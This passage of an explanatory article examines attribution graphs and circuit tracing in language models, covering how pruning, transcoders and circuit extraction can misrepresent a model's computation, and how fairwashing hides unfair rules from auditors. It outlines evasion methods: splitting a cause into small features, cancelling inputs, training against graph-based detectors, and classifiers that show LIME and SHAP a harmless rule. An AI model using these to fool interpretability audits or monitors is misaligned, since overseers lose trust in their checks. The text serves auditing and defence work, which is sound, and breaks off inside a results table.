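Some nodes are dropped before this ranking. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and a full graph soon exceeds the computer's memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore traced inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features, on the grounds that the rest were unlikely to matter. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which documents a third party's copy of the open-source tool, lists the same number as the default limit. A program applying such a limit has to estimate influence from a partly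 built graph. It starts at the output and first expands the nodes that seem most influential.

### A random walk backwards from the output

A node's influence score is also the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk starts at an output token, chosen according to the model's probabilities, and follows edges backward, stepping from node j to node i with probability A[j, i]. Edges only lead from earlier layers to later ones, so the walk never visits a node twice and always ends at an input token or an error node. In the small example, 81% of walks end at the word and 19% at the error node.

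If the walker returns to the outputs after each walk and starts again, the long-run share of visits to each inner node is proportional to its influence score. This is almost personalised PageRank. With ε as the restart probability, the PageRank scores are

p = ε · (w + (1 − ε) Aᵀw + (1 − ε)² (Aᵀ)²w + …)

if the restarts follow w and walks simply stop at dead ends. Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves w + Bᵀw, which is the influence score plus the starting probabilities. The other differences are that the walker follows edges backwards and prefers large edges, whereas the surfer chooses evenly among a page's links.

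The trick behind link farms fails here because every walk starts at the output. If someone adds a thousand features that excite one another but contribute nothing to the output, the walker never reaches them, so they all score zero. If the walker instead restarted at a node chosen uniformly at random, each of these features would have a minimum score to pass on. A group of features also can't trap the walker, because the graph has no loops.

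The anchor also excludes anything the model represents but does not express. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model safely continues with "removed", and a graph anchored at that word may not show how the model recognised the toxicity. They instead anchored graphs at a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations. When they switched off the features found only in the probe's graph in the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. When they switched off the features found only in the output's graph, the token changed every time and the toxicity score barely moved. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the probe-only features changed the token in a quarter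 of cases. An auditor who wants to know what a model has detected, rather than why it produced a word, therefore needs an anchor other than the output word.

The comparison with PageRank fails because an attribution graph's inner nodes can't be trusted in the same way. Personalised PageRank's guarantee of spam resistance assumes that the centre is trusted and that the pages near it are hard to take over. The auditor of a model can choose the prompt and observe the output, so both ends of the graph are secure. But a single training process shapes everything in between. Whoever controls that process can alter any inner node, and the score ignores any difference in how hard the nodes are to alter.

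A node gains influence by making a large contribution to a node that already has influence, even if that contribution does not change the result. This makes the two distortions below possible. They are derived from the published formula, not from reported attacks.

### Large inputs that cancel

Suppose a feature has three inputs of +10, −10 and +1. They add up to +1, which is enough to activate the feature. Their absolute values add up to 21, so the two large inputs each receive 47.6% of the influence and the +1 receives 4.8%. If only these three nodes are in the ranking, an 80% cut removes the +1. The printed procedure also removes one of the large inputs, because together they exceed 80%. The reader then sees either a single strong cause or a single strong suppressor, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

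Whether this is misleading depends on whether the large inputs vary independently. If they do, both matter, and the feature would be inactive without the +10. If one earlier feature drives both, so that they always rise and fall together, they cancel on every prompt, and the +1 alone determines whether the feature is active. Such a pair is the closest equivalent of a link farm in an attribution graph, since it receives influence in the graph without affecting the model's behaviour. Someone who fine-tunes a model might be able to create one, although the transcoder would also have to represent the two inputs as separate features.

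Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set negative edges to zero instead of dropping their signs. The +1 would then still receive only 9.1% of the influence, and the −10 would disappear, so the reader would no longer see that anything opposed the +10.

Adding up the inputs with their signs reveals the problem. The two large inputs sum to zero, so a graph that keeps only them accounts for none of the feature's input of +1. Mazur and colleagues make this kind of comparison for the feature that each of their graphs explains. After pruning, the signed sum differed from the true value by 12.4% on average for features that process the image and by 9.1% for those that process the text prompt. They checked only the edges that enter the explained feature, so a cancelling pair further back would need its own check.

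Signed sums can also mislead. Pruning sometimes improved the match in these graphs, which Mazur and colleagues attribute to the removed edges offsetting an earlier error by chance. They also warn that cancellations can disappear when they merge a feature's effects at different positions into one number. Reporting the signed and unsigned totals together is therefore safer.

Ablation can show whether a node's score is misleading, but only if researchers remove the right nodes together. Switching off the +10 alone would deactivate the feature and seem to confirm the input's high score. Switching off both large inputs would leave the feature unchanged, while switching off the +1 would deactivate it.

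### A cause in many small pieces

Now suppose that nine features feed an output directly. Eight have an influence score of 0.10 each, and the ninth, the cause an auditor is looking for, has a score of 0.20. The 80% cut keeps the cause and six of the others. If twenty features with a score of 0.01 each replace the cause, their combined effect on the output is the same. But the eight other features now rank above all twenty and account for exactly 80% of the total, so the cut removes every piece of the strongest cause.

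The recalculation before the second cut then hides the gap, because the eight remaining shares rise from 10% to 12.5% each and again add up to 100%.

Some splitting happens without any manipulation, as with the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph. Six other features in that graph promoted an initial D. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a feature that promotes the word "during". They tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, and no feature was active on all of them. Splitting across prompts is a milder problem than the twenty-way split, because it does not make any feature weak on a given prompt. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so the number of features per cause depends on the transcoder as well as the model. A manipulator who has to submit a model to an auditor's transcoder therefore has less control over the split than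 a developer who supplies both.

The obvious remedy is to treat similar features as one node. Researchers already do this by hand, but usually after pruning has removed the pieces of a cause split across several features. To catch such a cause, they would have to group features before pruning and rank the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. Arora and colleagues have since clustered features by what drives them and what they promote, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also groups features automatically. Any such method could miss pieces that a manipulator had made to look unrelated.

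Mazur and colleagues encountered an accidental version of the problem. Their image generator processes text and images in separate streams, and pruning both together could have removed whole regions of the network that contributed to the computation but had low scores. They therefore applied the 80% rule to each stream separately. Before pruning, they also merged each feature's appearances at different positions into one node, so a feature with a small effect in many places was ranked by its total effect.

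A simpler safeguard is to report how much influence the cut removed. Mazur and colleagues break down the value that each graph is supposed to explain. On average, features account for 62% of it, error nodes for 19% and input nodes for 10%. Another 5% falls below the thresholds they use while building the graph, and pruning removes the last 5%. For features that process the image, the error nodes' share rises to 30% and the features' share falls below half. In the nine-feature example, an auditor would learn from such a report that a fifth of the influence is missing, but not whether the missing part is a single cause split into pieces or many small, unrelated influences, because an 80% cut removes up to a fifth either way.

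Here too, ablation works only on groups. Removing one of the twenty pieces would change the output by about 1%, and the real effect may be smaller. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) switched off cross-layer features one at a time and found no effect for most of them, because other features did the same job. On average, only about 185 features per graph had any effect in Gemma-2-2B, and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. A researcher who ranked features by this effect would have to order the rest at random.

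### How well the score predicts ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested the score on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much the model's output changed. The influence score predicted this change better than the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, which did better than the feature's activation. They also compared each feature's influence on later features with what happened to those features after the ablation. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.72.

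This is good evidence that the score reflects real effects in ordinary models, but the test was easier than it may seem. Attention patterns stayed frozen during the ablations, so the experiment could not detect effects that work by changing attention, which the graph also omits. Ameisen and colleagues also note that direct effects between features are almost certain to match the graph under these conditions, so only the knock-on effects were a real test of the graph. The high average also leaves room for exceptions. Their scatter plots contain relatively few features with low influence and a large effect, but someone trying to hide a cause would need only one such feature.

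The replacement model matches the original exactly only after corrections for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tested it without those corrections on prompts that the original 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement model, with 10 million features, picked the same top token as the original on 50% of these prompts. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

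The ablations have to take place in the original model, because the graph describes the replacement model and an experiment there would agree with it by definition. Mazur and colleagues repeated the test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. They built 86 graphs, took the 30 most influential features in each, ablated them one by one in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The mean Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for those that explain text features, and single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs of features with the same predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect.

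The results support the method on a very different kind of model. However, the test covers only the 30 most influential features, which the score already ranks highly, so it would never have included the pieces of a split cause. A test for hidden causes would also have to ablate nodes that the cut removed, both individually and in groups.

Another way to test a pruned graph is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the model still gives the same answer. This test has proved unreliable. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only the pruned graph preserved the prediction between 0% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the threshold. Keeping more of the graph did not always help. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates at four successive settings were 12%, 12%, 0% and 38%. Removing a small set of nodes from an otherwise intact model disturbs it much less, and the paper describes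 this as the sounder test.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found the opposite failure in graphs built from pieces of a model's weights. The task was to predict words such as "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Some of the pruned graphs were small and looked easy to interpret, but they often reached close to 100% accuracy, much better than the full model. A faithful account of the model should reproduce its mistakes, so accuracy this high is a sign that pruning created a new mechanism. The paper's remedy is to choose graphs that still work when the parts left out are disturbed in the most damaging ways, and the resulting graphs were much larger.

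### Detectors built on graph statistics

Some researchers use the shape of the graph to judge whether an answer is right, without interpreting individual nodes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* for the steps that Llama 3.1 8B writes out while solving a problem. They built an attribution graph for each step, pruned it to keep 80% of the influence, and computed statistics such as the number of remaining features, the mean and maximum influence scores, and how densely the nodes are connected. A classifier trained on these statistics learned to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

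The table reports AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50. The tasks are logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Test task | Trained on the same task | Best rival method | Trained on one of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
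| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 61.6 (arithmetic), 45.8 (GSM8K) |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 69.6 (logic), 55.1 (GSM8K) |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 62.6 | 57.0 (arithmetic), 44.4 (logic) |

The graphs contain information about errors that the rival methods, based on output probabilities or raw activations, missed. But the detector is still far from dependable. To catch 95% of the incorrect steps, it would raise a false alarm on 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. It also transfers badly, since a detector trained on one task and tested on another did worse than the best rival method in five of the six combinations, and worse than guessing in two. Training on all three tasks at once restored most of the performance, so a single detector can learn several patterns, but it needs examples of each.

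*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions using retrieved documents, with graphs whose nodes are tokens. Wrong answers tended to have shorter paths and a higher maximum PageRank, meaning that one node dominated the flow of information. A detector that used these statistics and each node's PageRank was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct, but that is a weak baseline because models are often poor judges of their own answers. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found average differences in graph shape between correct and hallucinated answers about images, but it compared only 50 correct answers with 100 hallucinated ones.

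These detectors assume that a given graph shape means the same thing in every setting. Their poor transfer between tasks is evidence against this, and so is a comparison of two studies. Guo and colleagues associate concentrated influence with wrong answers, while Palit and colleagues found that influence was more concentrated in the layers where their probes detected concepts most accurately. The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of graph and different questions. But concentration is evidence of an error only in settings where someone has checked that the two occur together.

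The detectors also assume that nobody has manipulated the graphs. Zhao and colleagues found that statistics on node influence and activation contributed most to their detector. Without these statistics, its false alarm rate on arithmetic rose from 37% to 49%. Splitting a cause changes these statistics. In the nine-feature example, it lowers the highest influence score from 0.20 to 0.10 while the output stays the same, so a detector that treats concentrated influence as a warning sign would rate the graph as less suspicious. Both teams tested ordinary models that nobody had trained to change their graph statistics, so their accuracy figures apply to honest mistakes and don't measure how the detectors would perform on a model trained to evade them.

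## How the extracted graph can differ from the model's own computation

Because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, it is right about the original only if the transcoder works the way the original MLPs do. Transcoder training does not reward this. Its objective has two parts:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the gap between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output on the training texts. The sparsity penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes λ as a trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness, but faithfulness here means only that the outputs match. A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs by a different method, just as two programs can sort a list differently and return the same result. Using the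 model's method does not in itself lower the loss.

### A two-step calculation that looks like a lookup table

To see whether this matters, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they knew the correct graph in advance. The network takes four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Layer 0 has four neurons:

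e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. So e is 1 if a is true and b is false, f is 1 in the opposite case, and g and h do the same for c and d. Layer 1 has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

It outputs 1 only if both XORs are true, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs.

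Lange and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without activating any layer-1 features. It used only eight features, all in layer 0. Four each detected one of the combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly to layer 1's output. The other four each detected a false XOR and cancelled the matching intermediate values. A graph read from this transcoder runs directly from the inputs to the answer, as if the network had memorised four cases. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, recovered both steps.

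The original network does need the second step. If the layer-1 neuron is off, nothing writes the answer, and cutting the connection between the layers also breaks the calculation. But a researcher who ablated only the features in the graph would miss this, because the graph has no node for the missing step. The correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effects in Ameisen and colleagues' tests therefore does not measure how many steps their graphs skip.

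In online comments on the work, one reader doubted that the difference matters if the transcoder always gives the right answer. Another asked for inputs on which the two disagree. Such inputs are easy to construct for a lookup table written by hand, with four features of the form

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

whose sum equals i on all 16 inputs. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, the original network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. Lange agreed that unusual inputs would make a good test, but replied that two methods can also agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do, and still be different methods. The reader answered that he cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions.

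Both cases matter to an auditor. Suppose a loan model infers an applicant's ethnicity from their name and postcode, then uses that inference to refuse the loan. A graph that skips the inference would connect the name and postcode directly to the refusal. It might predict every decision correctly and still omit the use of ethnicity, which the auditor was looking for.

### Why skipping a step costs so little

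A shallow network can imitate a deep one, but it usually needs many more units, which the sparsity penalty should discourage. Lange and colleagues argue that cross-layer transcoders avoid most of this added penalty. Some features have to be active in layer 0 anyway to reproduce that layer's output, and once active, they can also write to later layers through extra decoders, the sets of weights that turn a feature's activation into output.

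Transcoders that only limit the number of active features don't penalize extra decoders. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty does depend on decoder size, but it joins all of a feature's decoders into one long vector and uses that vector's length. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of N layers has a vector of length √N. One feature writing to 16 layers therefore counts as 4, whereas 16 separate features, one per layer, would count as 16.

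Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to measure each decoder separately and add up the lengths, so that 16 layers would count as 16. They had not tried this, but a reader who tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The trial was informal, but it suggests that the √N discount is not the whole explanation. The penalty also levels off for strong features, so additional decoders may still add little to it, however they are measured. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would at least prevent the longest jumps.

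### Features created by repeated data

Per-layer transcoders cannot skip a layer, but they can replace the mechanism inside one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that computes the absolute value of every number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The layer uses two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same pairs. Olah then replaced 5% of the training examples with copies of one list, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. A transcoder trained on this data learned an additional feature that recognised the list and produced the whole answer at once. The original layer has no such feature and treats the repeated list like any other.

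The shortcut is advantageous because it uses one active feature instead of three to handle the list. It requires both repetition and sparsity pressure, and Olah found that their product determined whether it appeared.

The false feature appears in the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, a small increase in the first number of the repeated list changes only the first output. In the transcoder, it changes the first three. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, and the false feature disappeared. He also describes how a transcoder could get a misleadingly good score on this measure. Features with large weights that are barely active could imitate the right slopes while adding little to the training loss. He presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

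The repetition was in the transcoder's training data, and the layer never changed. Someone who supplies that data could perhaps plant a false feature in an explanation without changing the model, although Olah did not test this as an attack.

### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues also looked for skipped steps in real models. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number stayed about the same across layers.

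They then compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts, adding up the positive contributions to the most likely next token. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the total came from features in layers 0 and 1, while in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily across layers. Some of this difference is intended, because a cross-layer transcoder represents a feature that persists through ten layers only once, where it first appears, which makes its graphs much smaller. A high share for the early layers can therefore mean either that features persist or that the transcoder has skipped a step in the model's computation.

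Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". The per-layer graph contains a group of features that promote forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. On this reading, much of the prediction comes from general grammar, and memorisation adds a correction. The cross-layer graph has no verb-list features, and its paths lead back almost directly to individual words, which looks like pure memorisation.

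The verb-list features seem general. They responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. One commenter thought the case showed only that this transcoder had missed a feature. Lange replied that the training loss encourages such omissions, and that the team was collecting more cases.

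But nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt. Lange and colleagues accept that the model may look the phrase up, in which case the cross-layer graph is right and the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The suppression experiment is evidence against this, because suppressing the features affected text outside the licence, but it does not show how much the model relies on them when it recites the licence.

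Per-layer transcoders are not a dependable standard either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP it imitates in Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from features that closely copy single neurons. The remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own and tended to differ between training runs with different random starts. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers least resembled any neuron, which fits Lange and colleagues' account.

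Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the strongest neurons in each layer plus a small trained correction. It reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions better. So a lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that a replacement model will match the original's predictions more closely, let alone that it uses the same mechanism.

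An extracted graph can also be checked against a circuit that is already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had traced this behavior to neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the features extracted with a cross-layer transcoder were clearly relevant, but several hardly depended on the year in the prompt. The most influential one promoted large numbers in general, including 62 when the prompt year was 90. Goodfire could not say why, and one possibility is that the features behave correctly only in combination.

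### Worst-case tests of published circuits

Circuits that researchers find without transcoders can also fail, because a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on every input. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three well-known circuits match the model worst. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with the right name, the greater-than circuit, and a circuit that predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

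For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, making a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the input and gave everything outside the circuit the activations from the replacement. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

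| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

The name circuit did worst on sentences in which someone gives a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in such contexts. In seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst cases, the replacement was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" in these cases, even though the actual input did not contain it. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

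The test was stricter than the ones the circuits had originally passed, because the replacements could differ from the input in every detail instead of only in, say, the names. But all the inputs were ordinary examples of the task, none designed to defeat the circuit. A hidden trigger phrase would be harder to find. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 random samples give a reliable upper limit for the 99th percentile, but those samples would almost certainly not include a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs.

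### One behaviour, many circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the overlap between circuits extracted for the same task, defined as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they drew new samples from the same data and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. In one case, changing two technical settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers swap examples for equivalent ones.

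Studies differ on how much a prompt's wording changes the extracted circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to their subjects. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with almost no overlap between one group's circuits and the other's. By contrast, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording a rating instruction changed the circuit about as much as taking a new sample of data did. Wu and colleagues varied sentence structure, which may explain the larger effect. An auditor who extracts a circuit from one type of prompt can't assume that it covers other types.

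Makou and colleagues varied only how common the copied tokens were and found that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method and got a less reassuring result. He ran the name task on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and translated each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a plain statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common located it in the late layers.

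Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers that circuits of equal size pointed to, the disagreement rate fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits, so the extracted circuits carry some information. He also found that the circuits behaved differently, which rules out the explanation that they were interchangeable versions of one mechanism. His study covers a single model and task, but it suggests that Makou and colleagues' result does not extend to circuits extracted by different methods.

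The score meant to identify a good circuit depends on which edges the test keeps. Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the selected edges, with a common looser one, which keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has a selected edge. The looser test raised circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Sometimes a behaviour has several sufficient causes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of small networks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for something similar in three language models, using two-step questions. One question, about *The Lion King*, has the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they take when the model answers only the first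 step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases.

He then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer on their own. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. A report that named only one of these subsets would be correct but incomplete, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the other neurons had no such effect.

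### What a manipulator could use

If cross-layer transcoders tend to skip intermediate steps, a graph can mislead even when nobody is trying to game it. The developer of the loan model could extract a graph in good faith, find no node for ethnicity, and see no reason to look further. A dishonest developer who knew about the bias could hide it just by choosing to extract the graph with a cross-layer transcoder.

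When many subgraphs reproduce a behaviour about equally well, a small change to the model could alter which one the extraction returns without changing the behaviour or its real cause. Training that rewards a certain kind of graph could then produce that kind of graph through such changes. This is an inference, since none of these researchers trained a model to alter its own graph, and the unstable circuits mostly came from methods that do not use transcoders.

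Instability also makes manipulation less predictable. A developer who extracts the graph can try many settings and publish the most flattering result, but an auditor who uses different settings may get a graph that doesn't look harmless. Auditors can make their results harder to predict by choosing their settings only after they receive the model. To look for skipped steps, they can compare cross-layer graphs with per-layer graphs and cut the connections between layers in the original model.

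## Fairwashing: models that keep their behaviour and change their explanation

The researchers who measured these instabilities did not try to exploit them, but others have deliberately steered explanations since 2019. They have mostly worked with simpler models that use tables of data, for example to decide who gets a loan. The explanations are also simpler, usually listing which columns of the table mattered, with no graph of what happens inside the model. The literature calls these columns "features", a word that means something else in a language model. These studies are the best-tested evidence that someone can change an explanation while the model's decisions stay the same. Several teams have done it with different tools, and others have tested defences.

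### A fair-looking stand-in for an unfair model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Fairwashing* and demonstrated a method that leaves the unfair model unchanged. They imagine a company whose rejected customers demand an explanation. The company's model is too complex to read, so the company trains a surrogate, a small readable model that imitates the large one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. Many surrogates have similar fidelity, and some look much fairer than the model they are supposed to explain.

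Their program, LaundryML, searches for such surrogates among short lists of if-then rules. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λ · number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the original model give different predictions. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The company uses β to set how much fairness matters relative to fidelity, gets back 50 lists, and shows the auditor the one that suits it best.

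The table gives the best results for two public data sets, measured on the people who demanded the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues chose the surrogate with the highest fidelity among those that at least halved the gap.

| Prediction | Gap in the original model | Gap in the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending within two years, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

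They then ran a separate auditing tool on both models. Gender was the second most important column in the original income model and the least important in its surrogate. For reoffending, race fell from 5th place in the original model to 13th in the surrogate. But that surrogate disagreed with the original in a quarter of cases, and an auditor could reasonably object to that.

Explaining one decision at a time is easier for the company, because the surrogate has to match the original model's decision for only one person and look fair only among people similar to them. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same decision and had no gender gap.

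A surrogate made for one group of complainants might fail on other people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four data sets with four kinds of original model. Surrogates with less than half the original's unfairness still had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for a bank's marketing calls, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. The surrogates did almost as well on people whose data the company had not used to build them. They also transferred between models. One surrogate agreed with the neural network it was built for in 95% of cases and with three other kinds of model in 93% to 95% of cases. A company could therefore keep using the same misleading explanation after updating its model.

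Given these results, an auditor could not reliably detect fairwashing by asking for the surrogate's predictions on a second group of people and looking for a drop in fidelity, because the drop would usually be too small to prove anything. The 2021 study suggests measuring the scope for manipulation instead, by searching for the least unfair surrogate at each level of fidelity. That scope was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, so the income model was easier to fairwash.

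### Checking where a surrogate goes wrong

Fidelity measures how many errors a surrogate makes, but not their direction. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The table compares two surrogates that each match the model's decisions for 90 of the men and 90 of the women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Honest surrogate | 58 | 42 | 16 |
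| Fairwashed surrogate | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The honest surrogate makes the same kinds of error for men and women. It refuses a tenth of the people the original approves and approves a tenth of those the original refuses. The fairwashed surrogate's only errors are refusing ten men the original approves and approving ten women the original refuses.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents a test based on this difference. For each group, the test calculates how often the surrogate approves people whom the original model approved, and how often it approves people whom the original refused. It then measures how far these rates diverge between the groups. The auditor needs only the two models' decisions, so the company can keep its model secret. When Shamsabadi and colleagues halved the gap between groups in a surrogate for one model that predicts reoffending, the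 divergence rose fourfold.

The honest surrogate in the example also understates the gap, at 16 instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Let T be the share of the original's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same in both groups, then

surrogate's gap = original's gap × (T − F)

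which here is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16. Any imperfect surrogate of this kind makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer, whatever the company intended. An auditor therefore can't treat every understated gap as fraud and has to decide how much divergence to tolerate.

A company that knows the test can search for the fairest surrogate that passes it. For one model that predicts reoffending, which had a gap of 0.214, a surrogate with no gap passed when the limit on divergence was 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half of the unfairness. A stricter limit allows less fairwashing but is more likely to incriminate an honest company whose surrogate happens to make different errors in the two groups.

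### Hiding a rule from LIME and SHAP

Auditors can avoid the company's surrogate by running an explanation tool on the model themselves. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, work on any model that answers queries. To explain one decision, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and notes the model's answer for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these answers, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. SHAP replaces different sets of columns with typical values from the data. It then divides the difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and the average prediction among the columns, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

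Both tools test the model mainly on artificial records. Random changes can produce a defendant with a fractional number of previous offences, and combining columns from different records can produce a 19-year-old who has spent 20 years in prison.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that recognise such records and treat them differently:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data

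e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the discriminatory rule the company wants to use, and ψ is a harmless rule for the tool to find. Slack and colleagues trained a standard classifier to tell real records from altered copies of them.

They tested the method on three data sets, making f as discriminatory as possible in each. The first, COMPAS, covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and f predicted who would reoffend from race alone. The second described 1,994 US communities, and f predicted violent crime from their racial make-up alone. The third covered 1,000 German loan applicants, and f used only gender. The harmless rule relied on an invented column unrelated to race in the first two cases, and on loan payments as a share of income in the third.

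Before the attack, LIME's explanation for one COMPAS defendant gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other column about zero. After the attack, race had a weight of zero and the invented column had 0.42. The table shows how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanations of test records. The table's last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as f.

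| Data set | Removed from first place, LIME | Removed from first place, SHAP | Same decisions as f, SHAP attack |
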